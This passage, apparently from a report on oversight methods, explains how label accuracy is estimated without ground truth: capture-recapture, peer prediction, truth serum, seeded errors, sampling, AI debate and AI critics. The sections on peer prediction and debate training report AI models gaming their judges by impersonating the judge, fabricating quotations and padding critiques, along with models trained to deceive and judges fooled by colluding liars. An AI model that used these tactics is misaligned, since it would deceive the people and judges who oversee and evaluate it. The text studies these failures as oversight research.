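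*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) shows how much the independence assumption can matter. In its example, 200 subjects each take three tests, and on average 44 per cent test positive. The estimated prevalence is 18.3 per cent if the model treats the tests as independent, and 36.2 per cent if it allows two of them to err together on diseased subjects. Each dependence term adds a parameter to estimate, and the basic Hui–Walter model already has as many parameters as independent counts.

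Researchers can seldom compare such estimates with the truth. Lewis and Torgerson cite one study that did so, using three imperfect tests and 666 observations. The model estimated a prevalence of 42 per cent when the true figure was 54 per cent, and it overestimated the tests' accuracy.

### Damage that no reviewer can see

Capture-recapture is a simpler method, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Goldberg and Wittes applied the same reasoning to breast cancer screening, with mammography and physical examination as the two "catches". If two searches find n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is

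N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a town has 1,000 damaged buildings. From above, 600 of them look damaged and 400 look intact. Two reviewers study the same satellite images separately, and each finds 540 of the 600, with 486 in common. The first reviewer found 486 of the second reviewer's 540 buildings, or 90 per cent, which suggests that each reviewer finds 90 per cent of all the damage. The estimate is then

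540 × 540 / 486 = 600 damaged buildings

The estimate of 600 leaves out the other 400 damaged buildings. Each reviewer appears to miss 10 per cent of the damaged buildings but actually misses 46 per cent. The reviewers behave independently on the buildings they can see, since both found 486 of them, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9 × 600. Careful training, separate rooms and a third reviewer would not correct the total, but would make the agency more confident in it.

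The more elaborate models can estimate reading errors, but they also cannot detect evidence errors that all the judges share. From above, a building with hidden damage looks the same as an intact one, so judges will mark both as damaged equally often. Suppose 60 per cent of buildings in one town and 10 per cent in another are damaged, and 40 per cent of the damaged buildings in each town have only hidden damage. Hui–Walter will estimate damage rates of 36 and 6 per cent, which will fit all the counts perfectly. Dawid–Skene has the same problem with any number of judges, so even the extra counts from a fourth or fifth judge would not reveal the error.

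A different kind of evidence can reveal the gap. Suppose street photographs show damage to 700 of the 1,000 buildings, and are equally likely to show it whether or not the roof looks intact. They should then show damage to 70 per cent of the first reviewer's 540 buildings, or 378, and the estimate becomes 540 × 700 / 378 = 1,000. If the photographers mostly recorded damage that was also obvious from above, the overlap would be larger and the estimate would again be too low.

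### Rewarding judges for predicting one another

So far we have assumed that reviewers label in good faith. A paid worker, or an AI model in training, may instead give whatever answer earns the highest reward. Peer prediction is meant to make that the honest answer. It needs no answer key, because it rewards answers that help predict other people's answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives

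score = log P(other's answer, given this answer) − log P(other's answer)

Suppose half of all labels are "destroyed", and Ben gives the same label as Ana 80 per cent of the time when both are honest. Ana earns log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68, when their labels match, and log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32, when they differ. On average, she earns 0.28 for honest labels, −0.32 for random ones and −0.92 for reversed ones.

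Under certain assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying alone, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a greater reward. The theorem requires everyone to share the same expectations about how answers are correlated. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for large, diverse groups whose expectations differ.

But judges earn points for predicting other judges' labels, not for being right. If a neighbour phones Ana to say that a house with an intact roof has burnt out inside, she will probably lose points for labelling it "destroyed", because Ben can see only the roof. A written explanation might prevent this, since an expert who read it could work out why Ben would say "standing".

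Ana and Ben can also earn rewards by using a shared signal unrelated to the house. If both copy the AI's marks, they will always agree. Once the expert learns the pattern, each earns log(1/0.5) = 1, which is more than three times the reward for honest work. They can do this without conspiring, because each can notice independently that copying earns more.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions whose answers they withheld from the scoring. They trained a language model to deceive, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores, which restored most of its lost accuracy. The expert model that produced the scores was about 60 times smaller than the model being trained. Peer prediction was less dependable at spotting individual lies. The honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy on between 44 and 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models involved, where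 chance would give 50 per cent.

They also varied the number of liars in a group of four. With one expert model, a single liar scored worse than the honest participants, but when two or more lied, the liars scored better. With a smaller expert, the honest participants still scored better when two of the four lied, but results were mixed when three did. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not cover collusion.

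### Bayesian truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Prelec designed it for subjective questions, where nobody can look up the truth. In the version that gives both parts equal weight, someone who gives answer k receives

score = log(xₖ / ȳₖ) + Σ xⱼ log(yⱼ / xⱼ)

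Here xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is this person's prediction of that share, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second part penalises inaccurate predictions. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so they should expect their true opinion to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly is an equilibrium in a large group with shared starting beliefs.

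A related rule from Prelec and colleagues (2017) is designed to find the right answer rather than to reward honesty. It selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share of the vote most exceeds the share people predicted. Suppose 30 of 100 analysts recognise a faint sign that a house's ground floor has collapsed. They answer "destroyed" but expect only 20 per cent of the group to agree. The other 70 answer "standing" and expect 10 per cent to say "destroyed". The average prediction for "destroyed" is 13 per cent and its actual share is 30 per cent, so the rule selects "destroyed" even though most analysts answered "standing".

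The rule can therefore select the minority's answer when the minority knows something the majority has overlooked. It cannot help with the 400 hidden buildings, because every analyst would say "standing" and expect the others to do the same.

A group that coordinates can also exploit both methods. Suppose 60 honest analysts say "destroyed" and correctly predict that 40 per cent of the group will say "standing". The other 40 agree to say "standing" and to predict that only 1 per cent will. The average prediction for "standing" is about 24 per cent, but 40 per cent of the group say it, so it becomes the surprisingly popular answer. Under the truth serum formula, each colluder scores about 0.43 and each honest analyst about -0.29. The colluders lose points for their false predictions, but they gain more by making their own answer look surprisingly common.

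Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the surprisingly popular rule for AI models. Instead of asking the models for predictions, they calculated how often each model's answers occurred alongside the other models' answers across many questions. They proved that, in their setting, the rule does not give the right answer a larger average lead than majority voting does. They attribute this to language models having less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in human crowds. The unanimous mistakes Kohli reported are a reason to doubt that models always have less of this bias.

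Their alternatives, including an inverted form of the rule, consistently beat majority voting in their tests. They also prove that, if errors are independent, the best weight for a judge with accuracy x on a two-way question is log(x / (1 − x)). Using natural logarithms, a judge who is right 95 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and one who is right 75 per cent of the time gets 1.10, so one 95 per cent judge outvotes two 75 per cent judges.

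### Planting known errors

An organisation can also create a small answer key of its own by mixing seeded cases, which are items with known answers, into real work. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports the threat, then reveals that it was fictitious.

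Seeding can also keep reviewers alert. In a follow-up to the baggage-search experiment on rare targets, Jeremy Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses once targets became rare again.

Projected images test only how well a screener reads an X-ray, so a good score on them does not show that a checkpoint is secure. In 2015, ABC News reported leaked results from US Department of Homeland Security tests of whole airport checkpoints, including searches of people. The department's undercover teams had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 tests.

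To test someone reviewing an AI's damage map, an agency could reverse the labels on 60 houses whose state is obvious and count how many the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer corrects 42, the estimated catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 57 to 80. The agency must restore the correct labels before anyone uses the map. It should also plant errors that resemble the AI's own. An AI usually goes wrong on confusing images, so a reviewer who spots a flattened block labelled "standing" may still miss most of the AI's real mistakes.

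The pre-war radar test in Gaza was a form of seeding, but it measured only false alarms. Planting an evidence error is harder, because the agency would need a house that it knows is ruined but that looks intact in the image.

The seeded catch rate can be used to estimate how many real errors remain only if real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones. Ghanem reports that AI systems in a 2025 American government competition found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. On that assumption, there would have been 18 × 63/54, or 21, real flaws, and only three would remain. Nothing in the competition supports the assumption, and the true total could be far higher if the organisers planted familiar kinds of flaw.

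Ghanem proposes checking this directly by dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors planted independently. A reviewer who misses 60 per cent of the AI's errors and 30 per cent of the planted ones has a ratio of 2, which suggests that the reviewer and the AI share blind spots. But the calculation requires a set of the AI's real errors, which somebody has to find by other means.

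### Sampling on the ground

Once a town reopens, inspectors can visit a random sample of houses. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95 per cent confidence, they need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the agency expects about 10 per cent of the labels on a large map to be wrong and wants to know the figure to within 3 percentage points, it needs to visit 385 houses. That is enough if the houses are chosen at random from across the map. Visiting ten neighbouring houses at a time saves travel, but neighbours tend to share the same image quality and type of construction, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, the agency must multiply the sample by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, for a total of 1,076 visits.

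The reviewer's catch rate is harder to measure because only wrong labels count towards it. The 385 scattered visits would find about 38 wrong labels. If the reviewer had caught 20 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points would require 246 wrong labels, or about 2,460 visits.

Sampling the approved and reversed marks separately can reduce the number of visits needed. In the first table of 1,000 houses, the analyst approved 962 marks and reversed 38. Suppose inspectors visit all 38 reversed houses and a random 200 of the approved ones. They find that 20 reversals were correct and that 17 of the 200 approved marks were wrong. At that rate, about 82 of the 962 approved marks were wrong, so the analyst caught 20 of about 102 errors, or 20 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 14 to 28 per cent. If the inspectors had chosen all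 238 houses at random, the margin would have been about 15 points either way.

The agency should draw the sample while the town is still closed, so that inspectors don't visit only the streets that are easiest to reach. It should also keep the images and verdicts the reviewer had at the time. For each wrong label, someone can then check whether the image showed the true condition, as the researchers did after Typhoon Haiyan. Repairs and later collapses will still make the comparison less accurate.

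Small trusted samples are useful for AI judges too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends using such a sample to estimate the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. Hossain et al. tested this with 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight collections of factual claims, and their selection method chose plain majority voting every time.

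AI labels can replace only some of these checks. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the required ground-truth data by more than half. If that limit applied to the damage map, an agency that needed 385 visits would still have to make at least 193.

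## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

A reviewer who cannot work out an answer alone may still be able to tell which of two arguments about it is sounder. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge and rewarding the winner. Researchers have since tried this with both people and weaker AI models as judges. It has worked best when the debaters could show the judge something the judge had not seen.

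### The rules

Each AI system sees the same question and states an answer. The two then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example by following an instruction to choose the system that made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum. The systems may give the same answer, and neither is assigned a false one to defend.

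Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. Two copies of a model would debate many times, and training on the wins and losses would gradually change the model. If honesty turned out to be the best way to win, users could later take the model's first answer without holding a debate. Most experiments since have tested the simpler question of whether judges get more answers right after a debate.

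The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph that the judge cannot see. The debaters may describe it, and each may reveal a single pixel. The honest debater says that one spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the animal is a dog, answers that the spot is a blade of grass. But grass would continue above or below the spot, so the liar needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. Eventually the two disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest debater reveals it to the judge.

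The pixel ends the argument because neither debater can fake it. Irving and colleagues make such evidence a condition of the method. They write that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used handwritten digits and a small image classifier as the judge. Shown six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images. In each game the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it, but it could try all nine wrong digits. Without the rule that the liar must commit to a digit, the honest player won 74.4 per cent of the time.

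### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They model the judge as a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. If one AI system supplies an answer with a short proof, such a judge can check it. If two systems debate, and the number of statements also grows polynomially, the same judge can settle every question in a much larger class called PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. (Most computer scientists believe that the second class is larger than the first, but nobody has proved it.)

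The paper illustrates this by counting prime numbers, but the same steps apply to a damage map. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that images of 100,000 buildings show 41,300 collapsed roofs. The judge has no time to count them, so Alice must also give a figure for each half of the map, and the two must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After at most 17 rounds, they disagree about a single building, and the judge checks its image.

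The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras object that the original framework requires too much computation from the honest debater. They designed versions in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more computing power.

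The theorem's third assumption, that the question contains all the information needed to determine the answer and only the computation is missing, matters more for a closed town. Bob can lead the judge to the right image out of 100,000, but if that image shows a sound roof that hides a crushed ground floor, the judge will confirm the wrong count.

### Debates about a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on difficult comprehension questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters who had the story defended one answer each. The judge had not read it and saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The interface highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could quote selectively but could not pass off invented passages as real. The debaters were people, most of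 them from New York University's debate team, standing in for capable AI systems.

Debate was compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The expert had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The debates were about a third shorter and on average revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story.

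Dishonest consultants succeeded largely by leaving out evidence. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the decisive evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote it. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie.

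When the language model GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78 per cent against 80). The model quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and was poor at defending wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive.

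| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The stories came from the same collection as before, and the judges again could not read them. The AI judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win such debates, which also made the judge's verdicts more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

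Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations mattered. Without them, the AI judge did worse because lying was easier. It did best when it saw only the quotations. So on this task the debaters helped mainly by finding the right passages, and their rhetoric made the judge do worse. The researchers warn that without verified evidence, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

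Consultancy is also easy to beat if the consultant lies half of the time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a critique of its use as a benchmark. Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human consultants fooled the judge in 40 per cent of cases, which implies that judges believed honest ones about 88 per cent of the time. With a consultant who was right 90 per cent of the time, the same judges would have been right in about 85 per cent of cases. That is slightly more often than in the debates, but less often than the 90 per cent they would have achieved by accepting every answer without hearing any argument.

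### Debates in which everyone sees the same material

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, as in the earlier experiments. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge and the debaters saw the same material, and the judge's only disadvantage was usually that it was a weaker model. All the judges were AI models, which newer models have long since surpassed.

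Debate beat consultancy on every set. A more useful comparison is with judges who answer without help. Debate improved on that baseline when the article was hidden from judges, though they did better still when they could read it. When everyone saw the same material, debate gave a small advantage or none.

When the judge cannot see the source text, each genuine quotation from it supplies evidence and raises the accuracy the judge can reach. A judge who already has all the material can gain only from reading it better, and a model too weak to solve the problem may also be too weak to tell which argument about it is sound. Kenton and colleagues suggest that debate may also help less in this case because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates.

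The image questions seem closest to damage mapping, but they were college-level exam questions, and only one of the models could process images, so it had to act as both judge and debater. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether debate would help a person interpret a grainy image of a roof.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. With a single consultant, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. By the break-even rule for overriding, adding an opponent is a net benefit only if the AI is wrong often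 enough.

### An experiment with 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who may already hold a mistaken view. They wrote 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes none ever existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with research, not an existing market.

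The researchers recruited 507 judges and arranged for about half of each group to start with the wrong general belief. Each judge chose a statement, gave a confidence score, and then either read a debate or questioned a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges had no text hidden from them and received no verified quotations.

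| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent was statistically significant, as were both improvements from voting. The related question tested whether people would apply what they had learned to another part of the same topic. Results on that question also improved, but the improvement could easily have been due to chance.

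The main result, a 16-point rise, is encouraging but less solid than it looks. Among 92 people, the number of correct answers rose from 38 to 53, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final score runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A group that starts at 41 per cent would also tend to move towards 50 if its members merely guessed again, while the consultancy group started near 50 and could not improve in this way. Chance could also produce the 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores.

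Khan's judges reached 88 per cent, but the two experiments used different questions and different people, so comparing their scores is not a fair test of the effect of quotations. Still, the lower score is to be expected when readers have to choose between two confident accounts and can check neither.

Confident people were somewhat more accurate. Of everyone who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it, 61 per cent were right. Of the roughly 28 per cent who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 per cent were right. An organisation could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for another check, although a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

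### AI judges and juries

The AI judges in the same study made more than 75,000 decisions, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this change was not quite statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it. The debaters knew things that most human participants did not, which would also explain why people gained here although everyone saw the same material.

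A jury might make up for the weaknesses of a single judge. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) on judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. A varied jury could be harder to exploit, because its members would not all make the same errors.

For people, voting worked about as well as one would expect. Three independent jurors who are each right 61 per cent of the time would be right 66 per cent of the time by majority vote, and the confidence-weighted vote was right 65 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues calculated the voting figures by regrouping answers they had already collected, so no real jury voted. People who discussed the debate in small groups were right 63 per cent of the time beforehand and 62 per cent afterwards, and adding two AI models to the discussion did not significantly improve accuracy.

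Requiring juries of identical AI models to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. On panels of three, a lone juror with the right answer abandoned it 26 per cent of the time, while a lone juror with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 18 per cent of the time. With a mixture of models the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58 to 64 per cent. Larger panels were no more accurate than small ones. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come only from mixing models.

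Khan and colleagues had an AI judge decide each case several times and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for debate but slightly lowered it for consultancy, where repeating the judgement made the same deception succeed more consistently.

### Training models to convince a judge

A model trained to please a judge may learn to fool the judge instead, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as another's reward). They used mathematics problems whose answers they knew but withheld from the judge, a weaker model that did not change during training.

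In the ordinary set-up, a model wrote solutions and the judge scored them. The scores kept rising, but the solutions eventually got worse. The model had learned to write in an authoritative tone and to insert text impersonating the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such text.

In the debate version, a copy of the model critiqued each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected that solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than in ordinary training, which had no critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 in ordinary training and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with no answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, and so would not know when to stop ordinary training.

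But the critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials they wrote longer and longer critiques until they won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also cut short some explanations that might have helped. One version of the instructions told critics to confirm correct solutions, but late in training they rarely did, because they got no reward for it. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

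That trade-off may be acceptable to a developer, who wants a model that writes better solutions. But someone approving a damage map needs the verdict on each house to be right, and a critic that objects to everything does not help the judge distinguish between houses.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how well debate would label answers for use in training, but did not train any models. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged. They compared this with a setup in which a consultant defended its own answer without a critic. Performance was measured with a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

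Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. On the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked far less once a critic had spoken, and summarised its opinion as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same researchers, adds a set of maths problems and reports that debate helps judges above a certain level of ability.

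### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the counting debate because he could tell which half of the map was wrong, but sometimes nobody can locate the error. In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater supports a false claim with a long chain of steps that each look plausible. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step. The dishonest debater may not know where it is either.

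Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is false. An honest debater who must name the flaw but can only guess has a 1 per cent chance of picking the right step. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the judge examines a sound step and concludes that the objection was baseless. The judge would see the same result if the debater had mistakenly attacked a valid argument, and so cannot tell the two situations apart.

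In 2018, Irving and colleagues anticipated parts of this. They asked whether a debater could make a statement with a hidden flaw that the opponent would miss. They also considered simulations with random events, in which a liar could choose each event so that every step was believable but the final outcome was extremely improbable. Their usual remedy was to have the opponent name the first mistake, which works only if the opponent can find it.

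Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and does not have to find a flaw. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

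If an argument has 100 steps and one unknown flaw, the estimator can give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. Multiplying those estimates as if the steps were independent gives the whole argument only about a 37 per cent chance. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that some of the estimates are too low. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't offer a better estimate than 99 per cent, so it can no longer win the debate by hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself.

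Small errors in the estimates could also compound against an honest prover. If all 100 steps of an argument are true but the estimator gives each a probability of 99 per cent, the probability of the sound conclusion falls to 37 per cent. The guarantee therefore requires stability: small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. Honest provers need arguments with fewer fragile steps or with several separate lines of support, and some true claims may have no such argument. The guarantee also depends on training that brings both systems close to their best play.

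The protocol deals with flaws that are hard to find in an argument, but not with false premises that everyone accepts. If the estimator assigns a 99 per cent probability to "the image shows the house as it is now" but the image is two months old, the debate will skip the statement that matters most.

### Two debaters and one satellite image

In the earlier example of the house in the closed town, one debater says the house is destroyed, the other says it is standing, and both have only the image the analyst has. If the AI that made the map mistook a shadow for a collapsed wall, the second debater can point out that neighbouring houses cast the same shadow at the same angle, which the analyst can check on the image. Debate could catch many reading errors this way, provided the debaters read images better than the analyst and the analyst checks the image before deciding.

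Now suppose that the roof is sound but the ground floor has collapsed. Every visible feature supports the debater who says "standing". The other debater is right, but has no evidence to show and no reason to believe its own claim. Arguing for the true label is no easier than arguing for the false one, because neither debater knows which is true. The analyst will probably approve the wrong label, and with more confidence than before the debate, because the opposing case seemed weak. In the thousand-label example, even perfect debaters and a perfect judge would leave all 60 evidence errors in place.

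An opponent's silence is misleading for the same reason. Michael and colleagues found that debaters quoted somewhat less of the story than consultants did. They suggest that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent doesn't refute it. Trusting an unrefuted claim is reasonable when the opponent has read the whole story. In the closed town, an opponent may leave a false claim unanswered because it cannot see under the rubble either.

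Debate can still expose a claim that goes beyond the evidence. A debater might point out that the image predates the latest bombardment, or that the house is only six pixels wide. The rules would need to allow "we cannot tell from this image" as an answer. Irving and colleagues recommend rewarding debaters who admit ignorance, but only if they can defend that answer. If one side says the roof is too blurry to read and the other points to a clear, unbroken ridge line, the side claiming ignorance should lose.

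They also warn that debate becomes useless if this answer always wins. It easily could with overhead images, since none of them show the ground floor of any house. An agency might therefore accept only reasons specific to the house, such as cloud cover or an outdated image, and print a general warning about hidden damage for the whole map.

Reading time also limits the use of debate. The sessions that Michael and colleagues ran averaged about 1,000 words. At 250 words a minute, an analyst would need about 670 hours to read one debate for each of 10,000 marks. The agency would have to make debates much shorter, or use them only for expensive decisions and for houses on which two AI systems already disagree.

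### Could a debater bring in something new?

AI debaters may know things that are not in the image. For example, one might know that inspectors in a similar town found burnt-out rooms in 30 per cent of the houses with sound roofs. The analyst should then be no more than about 70 per cent sure that such a house is undamaged. Knowing this rate does not reveal which houses have burnt, but it corrects a false certainty. If the share had been 60 per cent, labelling every such house damaged would have improved the map, with 60 corrections and 40 new mistakes in every hundred. Debaters with background knowledge can therefore reduce evidence errors by using other people's inspections, which are evidence that the image does not contain.

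A debater may also present existing evidence that nobody had looked up. In Minab, a system arguing against the strike could have searched the internet and shown an officer the school's website, which would have exposed the error. A single assistant told to look for contrary evidence might also have found it, but a debater might search more persistently, because the side that is losing on the existing evidence gains most from finding more.

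None of the experiments described here tested debaters who had to gather evidence from the outside world. Their debaters worked from a fixed text, a fixed problem or what they already knew. The hidden-text results give some reason for hope, because debaters found the decisive passages in a long story for a judge who had never read it. But a war zone has no complete text to search, and software can't verify a photograph as easily as it can match a quotation. The judge would still have to check where and when the photograph was taken. Both debaters would also need access to the same archives, or one could show the only picture out of ten that supports its case without the other knowing.

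A debater can describe the missing evidence even when nobody has it. For a house with an intact roof, it might be a photograph of the street side taken after the last shelling. An agency with a budget for 50 photographs could run debates on a few hundred doubtful houses and send its photographer to those where a picture would settle the dispute.

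## AI systems as second reviewers

Debate needs two AI systems and a judge with time to hear both. In a simpler arrangement, one AI system, which researchers call a critic, lists possible flaws in an output and a person verifies them. The list can save the person from searching the whole output, but some of the flaws will be imaginary.

### OpenAI's critics for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise computer code. To get examples with known answers, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers rewarded the model during training for writing critiques like those ranked highly.

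The resulting critic and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases.

The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more nonexistent ones. When programmers edited a critic's list, they caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so they probably helped mainly by filtering the list.

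The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique found a serious one in 24 per cent of cases. In the rest, the reported problem was wrong or too small to matter much. Second raters who worked without critiques marked down only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers as heavily. The gap probably overstates the critic's help, because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading the critiques may have led some raters to give lower marks.

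### What newer critics find

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering statements or deleting necessary ones. The best of 11 AI systems, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the weakest caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports similar figures for errors planted in papers from several fields, where the best model caught 71.6 per cent and all the models together caught 83.3 per cent.

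The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A careful reader could have noticed this from the paper alone.

GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but wrote 512 comments, or about 51 comments per paper. If each comment took five minutes to check, one paper would take more than four hours. The 11 systems wrote 3,641 comments in total, including duplicates. Litvak did not count how many were wrong, and some may have described real flaws in the original papers. Without that count, nobody can calculate a false positive rate or say whether acting on the comments would improve a paper. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), on AI audits of code, gives a false positive rate beside every catch rate. This is easier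 for code because running it can establish the right answer.

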